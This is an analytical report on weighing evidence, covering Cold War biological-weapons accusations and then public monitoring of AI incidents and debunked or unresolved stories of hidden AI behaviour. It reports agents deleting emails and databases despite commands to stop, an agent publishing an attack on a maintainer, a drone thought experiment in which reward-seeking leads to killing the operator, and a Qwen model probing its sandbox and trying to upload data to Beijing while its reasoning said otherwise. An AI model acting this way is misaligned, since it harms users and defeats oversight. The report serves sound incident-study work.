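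The yellow spots contained pollen, which American officials suggested the attackers had mixed in to help people inhale the poison. Meselson, the Harvard biologist who in the same decade called the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible, worked with specialists in bees and pollen on another explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. The grains came from local plants and had lost their protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it. A weapons maker would have had no obvious reason to collect digested pollen. In 1984 Meselson and two colleagues went to Thailand, where a shower of yellow droppings fell on them from wild honeybees flying too high to see easily. Meselson was right about the spots but wrong about Sverdlovsk, which is a good reason to judge such claims by the evidence, not by who makes them.

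Defenders of the charge reply that bees can explain the spots but not the illness. *Katz and Singer Yellow Rain* (2022), a set of University of Chicago slides on two researchers who re-examined the case, points out that the Hmong, the Khmer Rouge and resistance fighters in Afghanistan described similar attacks and symptoms. The symptoms included vomiting, diarrhoea and rashes and, in the worst cases, bloody vomit and bleeding under the fingernails. Some defenders add that the toxins may have broken down before the later laboratories tested for them.

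The matching accounts from three countries are less convincing because vomiting, diarrhoea and rashes are common among people fleeing a war, and because interviewers who already suspected toxins may have influenced the answers. Bleeding under the nails is harder to dismiss. The laboratory failures remove the main evidence for the charge Haig made, but they do not rule out that Laotian forces, who did attack the Hmong, sometimes used another chemical. Meselson and Robinson's lessons, reproduced on the Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain* page, include that interviewers must avoid leading questions and that an independent laboratory must confirm any trace of a poison.

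The charge probably began as an honest mistake. American officials had evidence from sick refugees and a positive test, and two years after Sverdlovsk they had good reason to suspect Moscow of breaking the Convention. The mistake became harder to excuse over time. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reported that the Reagan administration was still repeating the accusation to Congress in 1987, years after its own army chemists had failed to find the toxins. Officials who knew of those results and repeated the charge without mentioning them were close to not caring whether it was true.

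### The AIDS campaign

The Soviet story about AIDS was a fabrication from the start. In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, which blamed the disease on Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick in Maryland. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), the letter also tried to turn Indians against the United States by claiming that the work would soon move to Pakistan, India's rival. The letter had little effect, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, did not return to the story for two years.

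In September 1985 the KGB told allied intelligence services that it was starting a larger campaign. *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (Kramer, 2020) quotes the message. The KGB said it wanted to create "a favorable opinion for us abroad", namely that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that had got out of control. The message is unusually good evidence of fabrication because the KGB specified what foreigners should believe and offered no finding of its own.

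The following month a Moscow weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, repeated the accusation and cited the *Patriot* as its source. The claim had now appeared in an Indian newspaper and a Soviet one, although both versions came from the KGB.

The campaign had no scientist behind it until Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, wrote a report arguing that researchers at Fort Detrick had made HIV, the AIDS virus, by joining a sheep virus to a human one. Copies circulated in 1986 at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare, Zimbabwe, and that October Britain's *Sunday Express* put the theory on its front page. By the end of 1987, the story had reached more than 80 countries in some 30 languages, according to American officials. Segal may have believed what he wrote, and a fabricated accusation spreads more easily when some of the people repeating it are sincere.

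Segal's report presented its claims as science, so scientists could test them. The genetic sequence of HIV did not match a combination of the two viruses. Researchers also found HIV in a blood sample taken in Kinshasa in 1959, long before anybody could splice genes. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged the KGB's part in the campaign.

### Laboratories in Ukraine

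Russia's accusations about Ukraine draw on a real American programme. When the Soviet Union broke up, it left dangerous germs, some from its illegal weapons programme, in laboratories across several new countries. The United States paid to secure them and to retrain the scientists. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts*, the United States supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites in Ukraine over two decades. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) quotes an earlier fact sheet, from March 2022, that put the cost at about $200 million since 2005.

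Ukraine owns and runs the laboratories. Russia knew this kind of work well, because until 2014 it sat on the board of an international science centre that approved similar projects in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Armenia. American scientists also worked in Russian laboratories until that year. These statements come from the accused government, but Moscow could have used its own files to disprove the claim about its board membership if it were false.

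In March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that the Pentagon was supervising at least 30 Ukrainian laboratories where scientists were trying to make plague, anthrax and cholera more dangerous. Much of Russia's evidence was papers its forces had taken from laboratories in occupied territory, where no neutral party could establish what had been there before. Russian officials had earlier made the same accusation about laboratories in Georgia and Kazakhstan, according to a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

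The UN's disarmament office repeatedly told the Security Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia correctly replied that the office relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not verify them. The office had no inspectors and would probably not have known of a secret programme, so its statements were weak evidence that none existed. But Russia still had to provide evidence of a programme.

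### Consultation and complaint

Article V of the Convention requires states to consult one another to resolve problems, including suspected cheating. Since 1991, any state party has also been able to call a formal meeting of all the parties. Only Cuba had done so before 2022. In 1997 it accused the United States of releasing a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, over the island, and the meeting did not settle whether the accusation was true.

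Russia called the second such meeting, which 89 states attended in Geneva from 5 to 9 September 2022. Ukraine and the United States answered its allegations, and the meeting ended without agreement. The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*, by the arms control specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, says that an overwhelming majority of those present rejected the charges. The written statements were more divided. A few states backed Russia, a larger, mostly Western group called the charges false, and a third group nearly as large as the second, mainly from the global South, took a cautious or mediating position.

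Zanders identifies the consensus rule as the procedure's basic flaw. The accuser and the accused must both agree to the outcome, so the meeting cannot find against either of them. An innocent state can therefore answer every question without being cleared.

Article VI lets a state take its complaint to the Security Council, with "all possible evidence" of its validity. On 24 October 2022, Russia became the first state in the Convention's 47 years to use the article, with a 309-page submission. Russia attached a draft resolution to set up a commission of all 15 Council members, which would report by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine.

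The draft needed nine votes when the Council voted on 2 November, but only Russia and China supported it. The United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the other ten members abstained. Speeches recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) show that several of the ten had judged the evidence inadequate. Norway's delegate had reviewed the documents and described them as mostly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. Mexico's said that Russia had not met the evidence requirement and that nobody could do such an investigation in 28 days. Ghana's sensibly proposed requiring a "compelling prima facie case" before any formal investigation. China's delegate said he had voted in favour because Russia's questions in Geneva had gone unanswered.

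The draft received only two votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. The Council president announced that it lacked the required number of votes. Zanders infers from this that the Council had treated the matter as procedural, which would mean that no veto was possible. But the president could have said the same about a substantive draft with too few votes, and many lawyers regard a decision to investigate as substantive. If they are right, a guilty permanent member can block an investigation of itself, and an innocent one that votes no will appear to be hiding something.

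In 2001 negotiators finished a draft protocol to the Convention that provided for yearly declarations, visits to facilities and independent investigations, but the United States rejected it. Records of such visits from before the war would have given neutral governments evidence beyond the two sides' assertions, although they could not have proved that no Ukrainian laboratory was working on weapons.

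### The American release of June 2026

Russia's accusation gained an unexpected source on 12 June 2026, when the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), then led by Tulsi Gabbard, published *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program*. It announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries and accused powerful people of covering up their existence. It did not claim that any of them made weapons. According to the Belarusian Investigative Center's *Antifake / Factcheck 26 June*, Gabbard wrote in 2022 that she was not convinced there were biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

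The evidence was four slides that mention pathogens left from the Soviet era, American training for Ukrainian scientists and the cost of several buildings, including about $3.5 million for a laboratory in Odesa. The information about two laboratories' permits came from an embassy website, so it was already public. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* (2026), the State Department had publicly described the Ukraine programme in April 2020.

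Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme, found that none of the material came from a finished intelligence assessment. It also agreed with the activist Laura Loomer that the last two slides came from a Russian briefing. The Kyiv Independent reported more cautiously that several graphics closely resembled Russian ones. Another slide contained an American assessment, quoted in Militarnyi's *U.S. Director of National Intelligence Caught Repeating Russian Propaganda*, that a veterinary institute in Kharkiv "almost certainly remains vulnerable to Russian information operations".

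Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported that within a week Russia's defence ministry was citing the slides as further evidence that Ukraine had broken the Convention. If Loomer was right, the ministry was citing its own side's material, the same circular confirmation as in the AIDS campaign, when a Moscow weekly cited a letter that the KGB had planted. This time, though, an American agency had republished the claim, which gave it much more authority. A network of pro-Russian bots also posted at least six fake videos about the release in a single day.

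Russia took its complaints back to the UN that autumn. On 20 October its diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a General Assembly committee that Ukrainian laboratories had been developing components of biological weapons, or still were, and that Gabbard's admission confirmed Moscow's complaints, according to *МИД* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency РИА Новости. Sputnik Србија's *Русија* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States had explicitly labelled the Odesa laboratory a "biological weapons store". The published slides refer to "Storage of BW Pathogens from Soviet Era". If that was his source, he described old germ samples, which needed guarding, as a store of weapons.

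Sputnik International's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reported that, the same week, Russia and 17 other countries asked the UN secretary-general to review the mechanism for investigating suspected use of chemical and biological weapons. The secretary-general used it to send inspectors to Syria in 2013. The mechanism covers the use of weapons, so it would not settle a dispute over what a laboratory is developing.

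### From a real laboratory to an imaginary weapon

The AIDS and Ukraine accusations both start from facts that the accused state had kept partly secret or that few people knew about. Fort Detrick was the centre of the American biological weapons programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969. The Pentagon paid for laboratories in Ukraine that handled anthrax. DisinfoWatch's *Tulsi Gabbard Biolab Report Feeds Russian State Anti-Ukraine Media Narratives* describes how the accusers merge the real laboratories and American money with a weapons programme for which there is no public evidence.

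Such an accusation works because people who confirm that a laboratory holds anthrax feel that they have also confirmed a weapons programme. But finding anthrax barely changes the odds of a weapons programme, because an ordinary veterinary service may well store it too. Stronger evidence would be something a veterinary service has no use for, such as large fermenters running where no vaccine is being made, or munitions designed to spray germs. Russia's complaint did not persuade the Council that Russia had such evidence.

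The accusers also demand that the accused prove a negative. An accuser who alone decides what counts as an answer can keep a question open for as long as that is useful. If Ukraine opened one laboratory, Russia could say that the work had moved to another, or that staff had destroyed the evidence, a claim it made in March 2022. More than four years later, Vorontsov was still telling the UN that Russia's questions had no clear answer.

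Historians can read the KGB's own statement of its goal for the AIDS story, but the case that the Ukraine charge was fabricated rests on Russia's conduct. Russia had approved similar projects elsewhere, rejected every explanation, and took to the Security Council much the same documents that had failed to persuade the meeting in Geneva. This is good evidence that the officials behind the charge did not care whether it was true, although some Russians who repeat it may believe it.

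Haig's charge was also more plausible because the Soviet Union did have a secret, illegal weapons programme. But his government named a specific poison and shared samples, so other chemists were able to show that the charge was wrong.

### The double agent

The United States is partly to blame for any genuine belief among Russian officials that it has hidden biological weapons. In the late 1960s, American intelligence began feeding Moscow false information that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) made the operation widely known. One of its channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the FBI and the CIA. Other agents passed on similar stories, so an analyst in Moscow could have mistaken reports that all originated with the United States for independent sources.

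The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and it and the Soviet Union both signed the Convention in 1972. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. A Soviet leader who trusted the planted reports would have concluded that the Americans were cheating and that stopping the Soviet programme would be dangerous.

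Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, call the deception "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their conclusion that the operation may have reinforced Soviet officials' existing belief that the United States had never ended its own programme, a belief that gave the Soviet programme impetus.

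The deception cannot have started the Soviet programme, which dated from the 1920s. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to expand it, including promises from their own scientists that genetic engineering would produce new kinds of weapon. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records, and laboratory scientists might not have known why the leadership approved the money. Historians would need the decision papers of the early 1970s to measure the effect of Polyakov's reports, but Russia keeps its archives on the programme closed.

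## Searching public posts for AI incidents

Outsiders cannot read an AI company's logs, but users see some misbehaviour directly, such as when a coding assistant deletes the wrong files on their computer. Many users post screenshots. Researchers now search for these posts, much as HealthMap searches the news for disease outbreaks.

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searches public posts for AI incidents with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its prototype and first results. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned (unintended) goals, but it also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. This category is much wider than the word "scheming" suggests, since it includes an assistant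 that openly ignores an instruction.

### From posts to incidents

The team searched X for posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, use a word associated with misbehaviour ("sabotage") or alarm ("terrifying"), and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts. It was instructed to keep any doubtful ones, and it kept 183,420 posts. The paper's abstract calls these "transcripts", but a post needed only an image to qualify. Elsewhere the paper describes them more accurately as reports that "may or may not be credible".

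A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9, with instructions to mark down jokes, advertising, ordinary errors and behaviour the user had deliberately provoked. Posts that scored at least 5 counted as credible. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than an innocent one. A post could still score 5 if the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were "some credibility concerns". Only 895 posts met the threshold, and the model rejected the other 99.5%.

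Finally, the team merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. For example, it counted 112 posts about an agent built with the OpenClaw software as one incident. The agent had removed hundreds of emails from a user's inbox despite repeated commands to stop.

Some duplicates remained. The team counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five separate incidents, although by the paper's own descriptions two were about the same deleted database, two were about the same wiped codebase and one was a round-up of mistakes by several products. The database deletion appears to be the one Fortune reported in July 2025, before the study period began. These errors barely change the total, but they show that the date of a post can be a poor guide to the date of an event. The paper describes the last step, separating posts into incidents, as manual review, and its software list gives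 Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

### Checking the 698

Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard links to shared conversations as impossible to fake, but anybody can doctor a screenshot. They relied mainly on the scoring model to reject fakes, exaggerated claims, ordinary malfunctions and laboratory experiments, usually from the post alone. They looked into the background of some incidents and suggest that anyone who needs more certainty contact the poster.

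The researchers compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. The comparison is fair if the purpose is to find problems worth investigating. But a screenshot doesn't show why an AI system did something, just as a patient's report doesn't show that the medicine caused the illness.

Even an authentic transcript can mislead. In one listed incident, an agent recommended a design that kept it in a central role, then "admitted" to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. A chatbot may give such an answer because the question suggested it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves advise extra caution about incidents that depend on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what produced its behaviour.

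The incident with the highest score, an 8, had better support. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which had not called for such a response. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

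To test the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The researchers used a version that squares the difference between two scores, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. The kappa was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' combined scores. The paper presents the model's result as better than the agreement between the experts, but the comparison favors the model because an average of two ratings is usually steadier than either rating alone. The researchers had also picked the model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts.

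Kappa is also a weak test of the threshold because it counts scores of 4 and 5 as close to agreement, even though only the 5 makes a post an incident. Most of the incidents are right at that boundary.

The paper does not estimate how many of the 698 are false. As in other searches for rare events, even a low error rate could produce many false reports. If the model wrongly passed 1 in every 1,000 irrelevant posts, about 183 of the 895 credible reports would be false, or 20%. At 1 in 500, the share would be about 41%. A test on 52 hand-picked posts cannot distinguish between error rates that small. A better test would be to draw 100 of the 698 at random, ask the people who posted them for logs, and count how many the logs support.

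The Observatory also misses real incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users don't post on X and many companies forbid employees to share such material.

### The fivefold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Statistical tests showed that the increase was very unlikely to be due to chance, but such tests cannot identify its cause.

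Growth in general discussion of AI explains only part of the 4.9-fold rise. In the team's two comparison counts over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves an unexplained rise of about 2.9-fold.

Other changes could explain the rest. The number of incidents the Observatory finds is roughly a product of four things:

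incidents found = uses of AI × misbehaviour per use × share posted × share detected

If people used agents twice as much and became one and a half times as likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong, the count would triple without any change in how often an agent misbehaved. Both changes are plausible. Several companies released new agents during those months, OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and a famous case like the deleted emails may have encouraged other users to post their own.

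Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use of agents, more capable models or changes in reporting could each have contributed to the rise, and that their method cannot reliably track a model's tendency to scheme. To do so, they would need to know how many times the systems ran without incident, which only the companies know. The rise is good evidence that users are posting a larger number of convincing reports of misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that the models are getting worse, because greater use alone would produce more real incidents.

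Later figures do not show steady growth either. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. The July figure is close to the 319 found in the 32 days to 12 March. If the Observatory was still counting the same way, its monthly total must have fallen by nearly half between March and June.

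The incidents were also mostly minor. According to Common Dreams, the researchers described the deception they found as largely "low-stakes". The paper reports some serious damage, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, but acknowledges that poor understanding of instructions could explain these cases as well as scheming could.

### Other public signals

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked what else outsiders could monitor for loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside human direction. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 kinds of evidence. These include users' transcripts, network traffic, leaked material in public code repositories, government purchasing records and incident databases. Most of the signals have innocent explanations too:

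| Public signal | What it might show | Innocent or staged cause |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots of a chatbot defying its user | Scheming | A malfunction, a misleading prompt or a publicity stunt |
| Unusual traffic to companies that run AI models | An agent working without permission | Software developers using the same services |
| Activity that continues for days without a break | An agent running by itself | A program that somebody scheduled |
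| An account with no history elsewhere online | An invented identity | A person who values privacy |
| AI accounts that seem to coordinate | Agents working together | People running accounts that supposedly belong to agents |

The paper gives its highest ratings to transcripts and to work that is far more thorough than the task requires. The rating for thoroughness came largely from interviews with three experts, who acknowledged that they knew of no confirmed attack by a rogue AI system to test it against. An agent doing exactly what its user wants may also be more thorough than a person. The high rating for transcripts does not independently support the Observatory, because Shaffer Shane was the paper's expert adviser.

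Some interviewees also warned that AI companies have commercial reasons to publicise dramatic stories about their systems. Bollinger and colleagues therefore recommend treating a company's disclosures, whether alarming or reassuring, like those of any other interested party and looking for separate technical evidence.

The researchers acknowledge that public evidence cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that the most useful records, such as a company's internal logs, are not public. Connecting an odd pattern to a particular AI system is harder than noticing the pattern. A security engineer told them about years of attempts to flag unusual computer activity automatically, saying "we never really succeeded at that". The project lasted twelve weeks and had no confirmed incident on which to test its methods.

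Such incidents soon followed, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed that summer's incidents at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The decisive evidence about Hugging Face came from companies' internal records, so the German wiki case is a better example of what outsiders can do.

### Machines and editors

Two well-known collections of AI incidents rely mostly on the news. The first is the OECD's monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service groups news articles into events, of which about 1,000 a day concern AI. Language models label each event as an incident if it caused harm, a hazard if it plausibly could, or unrelated. They then label the individual articles, and the monitor uses the most common label. Another model writes a title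 and summary and looks for earlier entries about the same event.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. That may explain why the monitor logged the wiki incident at least twice. The OECD says it does not verify the articles' accuracy, and it publishes no error rate for the labels. The OECD's description of the monitor gives the daily total of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

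OECD's *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Theft of U.S. AI Models* shows how an allegation can be labeled an incident. The machine-written summary correctly says that the American government "has accused" Chinese entities of copying AI models, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. But the explanation for the label states that "this harm is realized" and classifies the event as an AI incident because it violated intellectual property rights. The accusation may be true, but the label adds no evidence for it, and neither does the vote among articles when they all repeat one accusation.

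The monitor also created an entry from the Observatory's July total. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes over 300 "real-world incidents" in which AI systems escaped control, lied or ignored instructions. Eastern Eye reports that the Observatory defines an incident more narrowly, as a case with clear evidence "suggesting" scheming or related behaviour. The Observatory had counted users' posts, a news story had reported the count, and the monitor had turned it into an entry about realised harm that no longer reflected the doubts about individual posts.

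The OECD's data are more useful as a record of what newspapers cover. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses them this way, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking how much coverage each gets over time.

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors to review reports and decide which belong to the same incident. An editor can notice that an article describes an accusation rather than an established fact, but may be no better than a machine at finding out whether the accusation is true. The entry on chatbots' errors after Charlie Kirk's murder, for example, depended on a single report. Human review also takes time, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X. The gap may include both real incidents that never reached the news and false positives in their count.

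The AI Incident Database has begun testing language models for part of the work. Its *Scalable AI Incident Classification* says that the number of reports could grow dramatically, and that the models should be used only if their quality is acceptable. The database can measure that quality by running the models on incidents its editors have already classified, and can publish how often the models and editors disagree.

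## False and unproven reports of hidden AI behaviour, 2023 to 2026

The Observatory and the incident databases sort thousands of reports and can examine only a few closely. Four stories that reached large audiences between 2023 and 2026 received much more scrutiny. It discredited three of them, which described a military drone killing its operator, AI agents plotting against people, and a model hacking an American intelligence agency. The fourth, about a Chinese model trying to contact a server in Beijing, is still unresolved.

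### The drone that killed its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. In his account, the drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it to stop, so it killed the operator for getting in the way of its objective. After more training taught it not to do that, it attacked the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders. Hamilton was warning his audience not to rely too much on AI.

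A screenshot of the society's report on the summit spread online. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a tweet, shared hundreds of times, which stated that the Air Force had trained the drone and that the drone "started attacking the human operators". The word "simulation" appeared only in the attached screenshot, so someone skimming the tweet could think that a drone had attacked real people.

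On 2 June the society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place, and said people seemed to have taken the colonel's comments out of context. The two explanations don't quite agree, because if Hamilton misspoke, the people who reported a simulation had understood him correctly.

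The Air Force's denial alone would have been weak evidence, but Hamilton's correction was much stronger because he was the only source for the story. Nobody had produced a log, a video or a second witness, so no evidence remained once he withdrew his account. Full Fact could not check which simulations the Air Force had run. Hamilton's employer may have pressed him to correct himself, but that possibility is not evidence that a test took place.

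The story was easy to believe because its logic is sound. Suppose a drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys, and the operator calls off 3 strikes out of 10. The drone scores 7 points if it obeys and 10 if nobody can stop it, so training that rewards only points will favour getting rid of the operator. If the designers subtract points for killing the operator, the drone can still score 10 by cutting the radio link. Hamilton said the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to know this outcome was plausible. That is a reasonable point, but anyone can work out the story on paper, so its plausibility was no evidence that somebody had run the test.

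### Conspiring agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people watch, opened on 27 January 2026. Within three days, screenshots of agents threatening humanity had drawn millions of views on X, and news outlets were repeating the story before anyone had checked the site's records. This chronology comes from AI CERTs' *Disinformation Fallout* (2026), whose full title describes the alleged uprising as "fully debunked". AI CERTs promotes professional certifications and warns that some of its content may be AI-generated, so it is a weak source by itself. The most useful figures in *Disinformation Fallout* come from Wiz, a cybersecurity company.

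On 2 February Wiz confirmed that Moltbook had left its database open. Anyone with the site's public key could read and change the data, including about 1.5 million tokens, the secret codes that identify agents to the site. An outsider with a token could post as that token's agent. Testers also got agents to write the same threats that had gone viral by prompting them through the open interface. Others traced many of the screenshots to old or invented images.

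The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 accounts, an average of 88 per owner, so dozens of agents that agreed might have been following one person's instructions. Readers who took the number of agents as a sign of a spreading conspiracy made the same mistake as someone who counts rewrites of a wire story as separate reports.

After these discoveries, a screenshot of a threat on Moltbook was almost no evidence of what an agent intended. AI CERTs goes further and concludes that people had scripted the threats. The tests show that people could have done so, and they make it the most likely explanation for the most dramatic posts. But an agent with a general instruction to join the discussion might also have written something similar by imitating science fiction. Only the site's records could show how many posts were written each way, and the founders had not published a full account.

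The security hole was a real incident that exposed private messages and about 35,000 people's email addresses. It also let strangers take over agents that might have had access to their owners' other accounts. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of learning about it. Shaanan Cohney, one of the experts AI CERTs quotes, called the site "performance art" and thought the real danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read and obey.

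### "NSA confirms a breach"

The rumour about the National Security Agency (NSA) began with an accurate quotation. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke at a hearing about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had strong hacking abilities and was available only to selected organisations. He said that General Joshua Rudd, head of the US military's Cyber Command, had told him that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Shashank Joshi quoted the remark in The Economist.

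Over the following weekend, social media users changed the quotation to "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Warner had been talking about an internal test. Red teams, who attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses, had reportedly used Mythos on the agency's classified networks. The new wording presented the test as an intrusion and the testers' tool as the attacker. It also made the claim seem more authoritative by attributing it to the NSA, which had not said what the test found. Warner was repeating what a general had told him.

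Joshi responded on X that the remark should not be read literally and that he should have added caveats. He wrote that the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions. The word "surely" suggests that he was inferring the conditions and had no report of them. The inference is reasonable because the American government keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet, so the testers probably gave Mythos a starting point inside them.

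Warner was arguing that companies should have to let someone test advanced models before release. The remark helped his case, which is a good reason to ask exactly what the testers did, but neither that nor Joshi's correction makes it false. If Warner's account was even roughly right, Mythos helped testers get into secret systems much faster than they could have alone. A reader who remembers only that the NSA story was debunked could miss this.

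Other news about Mythos may have made the rumour more convincing. On 12 June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable 5, the version that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic said that to comply it would have to suspend both for all customers. Joshi's article was about the ban, so people began misquoting it only after the government had acted. But someone who believed that Mythos had hacked the NSA could easily take the ban as the government's response.

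### Qwen and the server in Beijing

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (2026), dated 26 October, reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to upload data to Beijing. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had a record from its own test, whereas the people who spread the first three stories had a speech, some screenshots and a senator's remark. Qwen is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Many organisations choose such models because they assume their data will then stay on their premises.

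Cohere tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the tasks of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule to detect an attack in which someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and runs it. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, on Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

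Nothing reached Beijing, because Cohere's sandbox (a sealed test environment) had no internet connection. A successful upload would not have revealed much. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the command contained only a fixed string, without the file list or network settings that the model had just read. Either a spy or a program testing an ordinary upload might send a harmless string first to test the connection.

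Some of the publicity went beyond this evidence. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, warned that Qwen models might try to contact servers in China without prompting, although Cohere had reported on only one model. The headline of AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) implied concealment, but the only apparent evidence for that was the mismatch between the model's reasoning and its action. Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that The Register found the same reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. That looks more like muddled output than a plan to deceive, though a muddled agent can still do damage if it has access to a company's network.

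#### A very rare event

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls to the model. It calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts a week. This assumes that ordinary work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did. The rate may also be imprecise, since Cohere published the record of only one attempt. If that was the only one it saw, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one-fortieth of the observed rate to about 5.6 times the observed rate.

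When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This offers little reassurance, because something so rare would almost never happen twice in a row, whether the cause was a hidden instruction or an accident. Even if this prompt triggered an upload once in every 1,000 runs, a single repeat would produce no upload 99.9% of the time.

To look for a trigger, Cohere's researchers then gave the model the beginning of its own command and let it finish the line hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote the address from which servers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal the keys. When the researchers added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's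 watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

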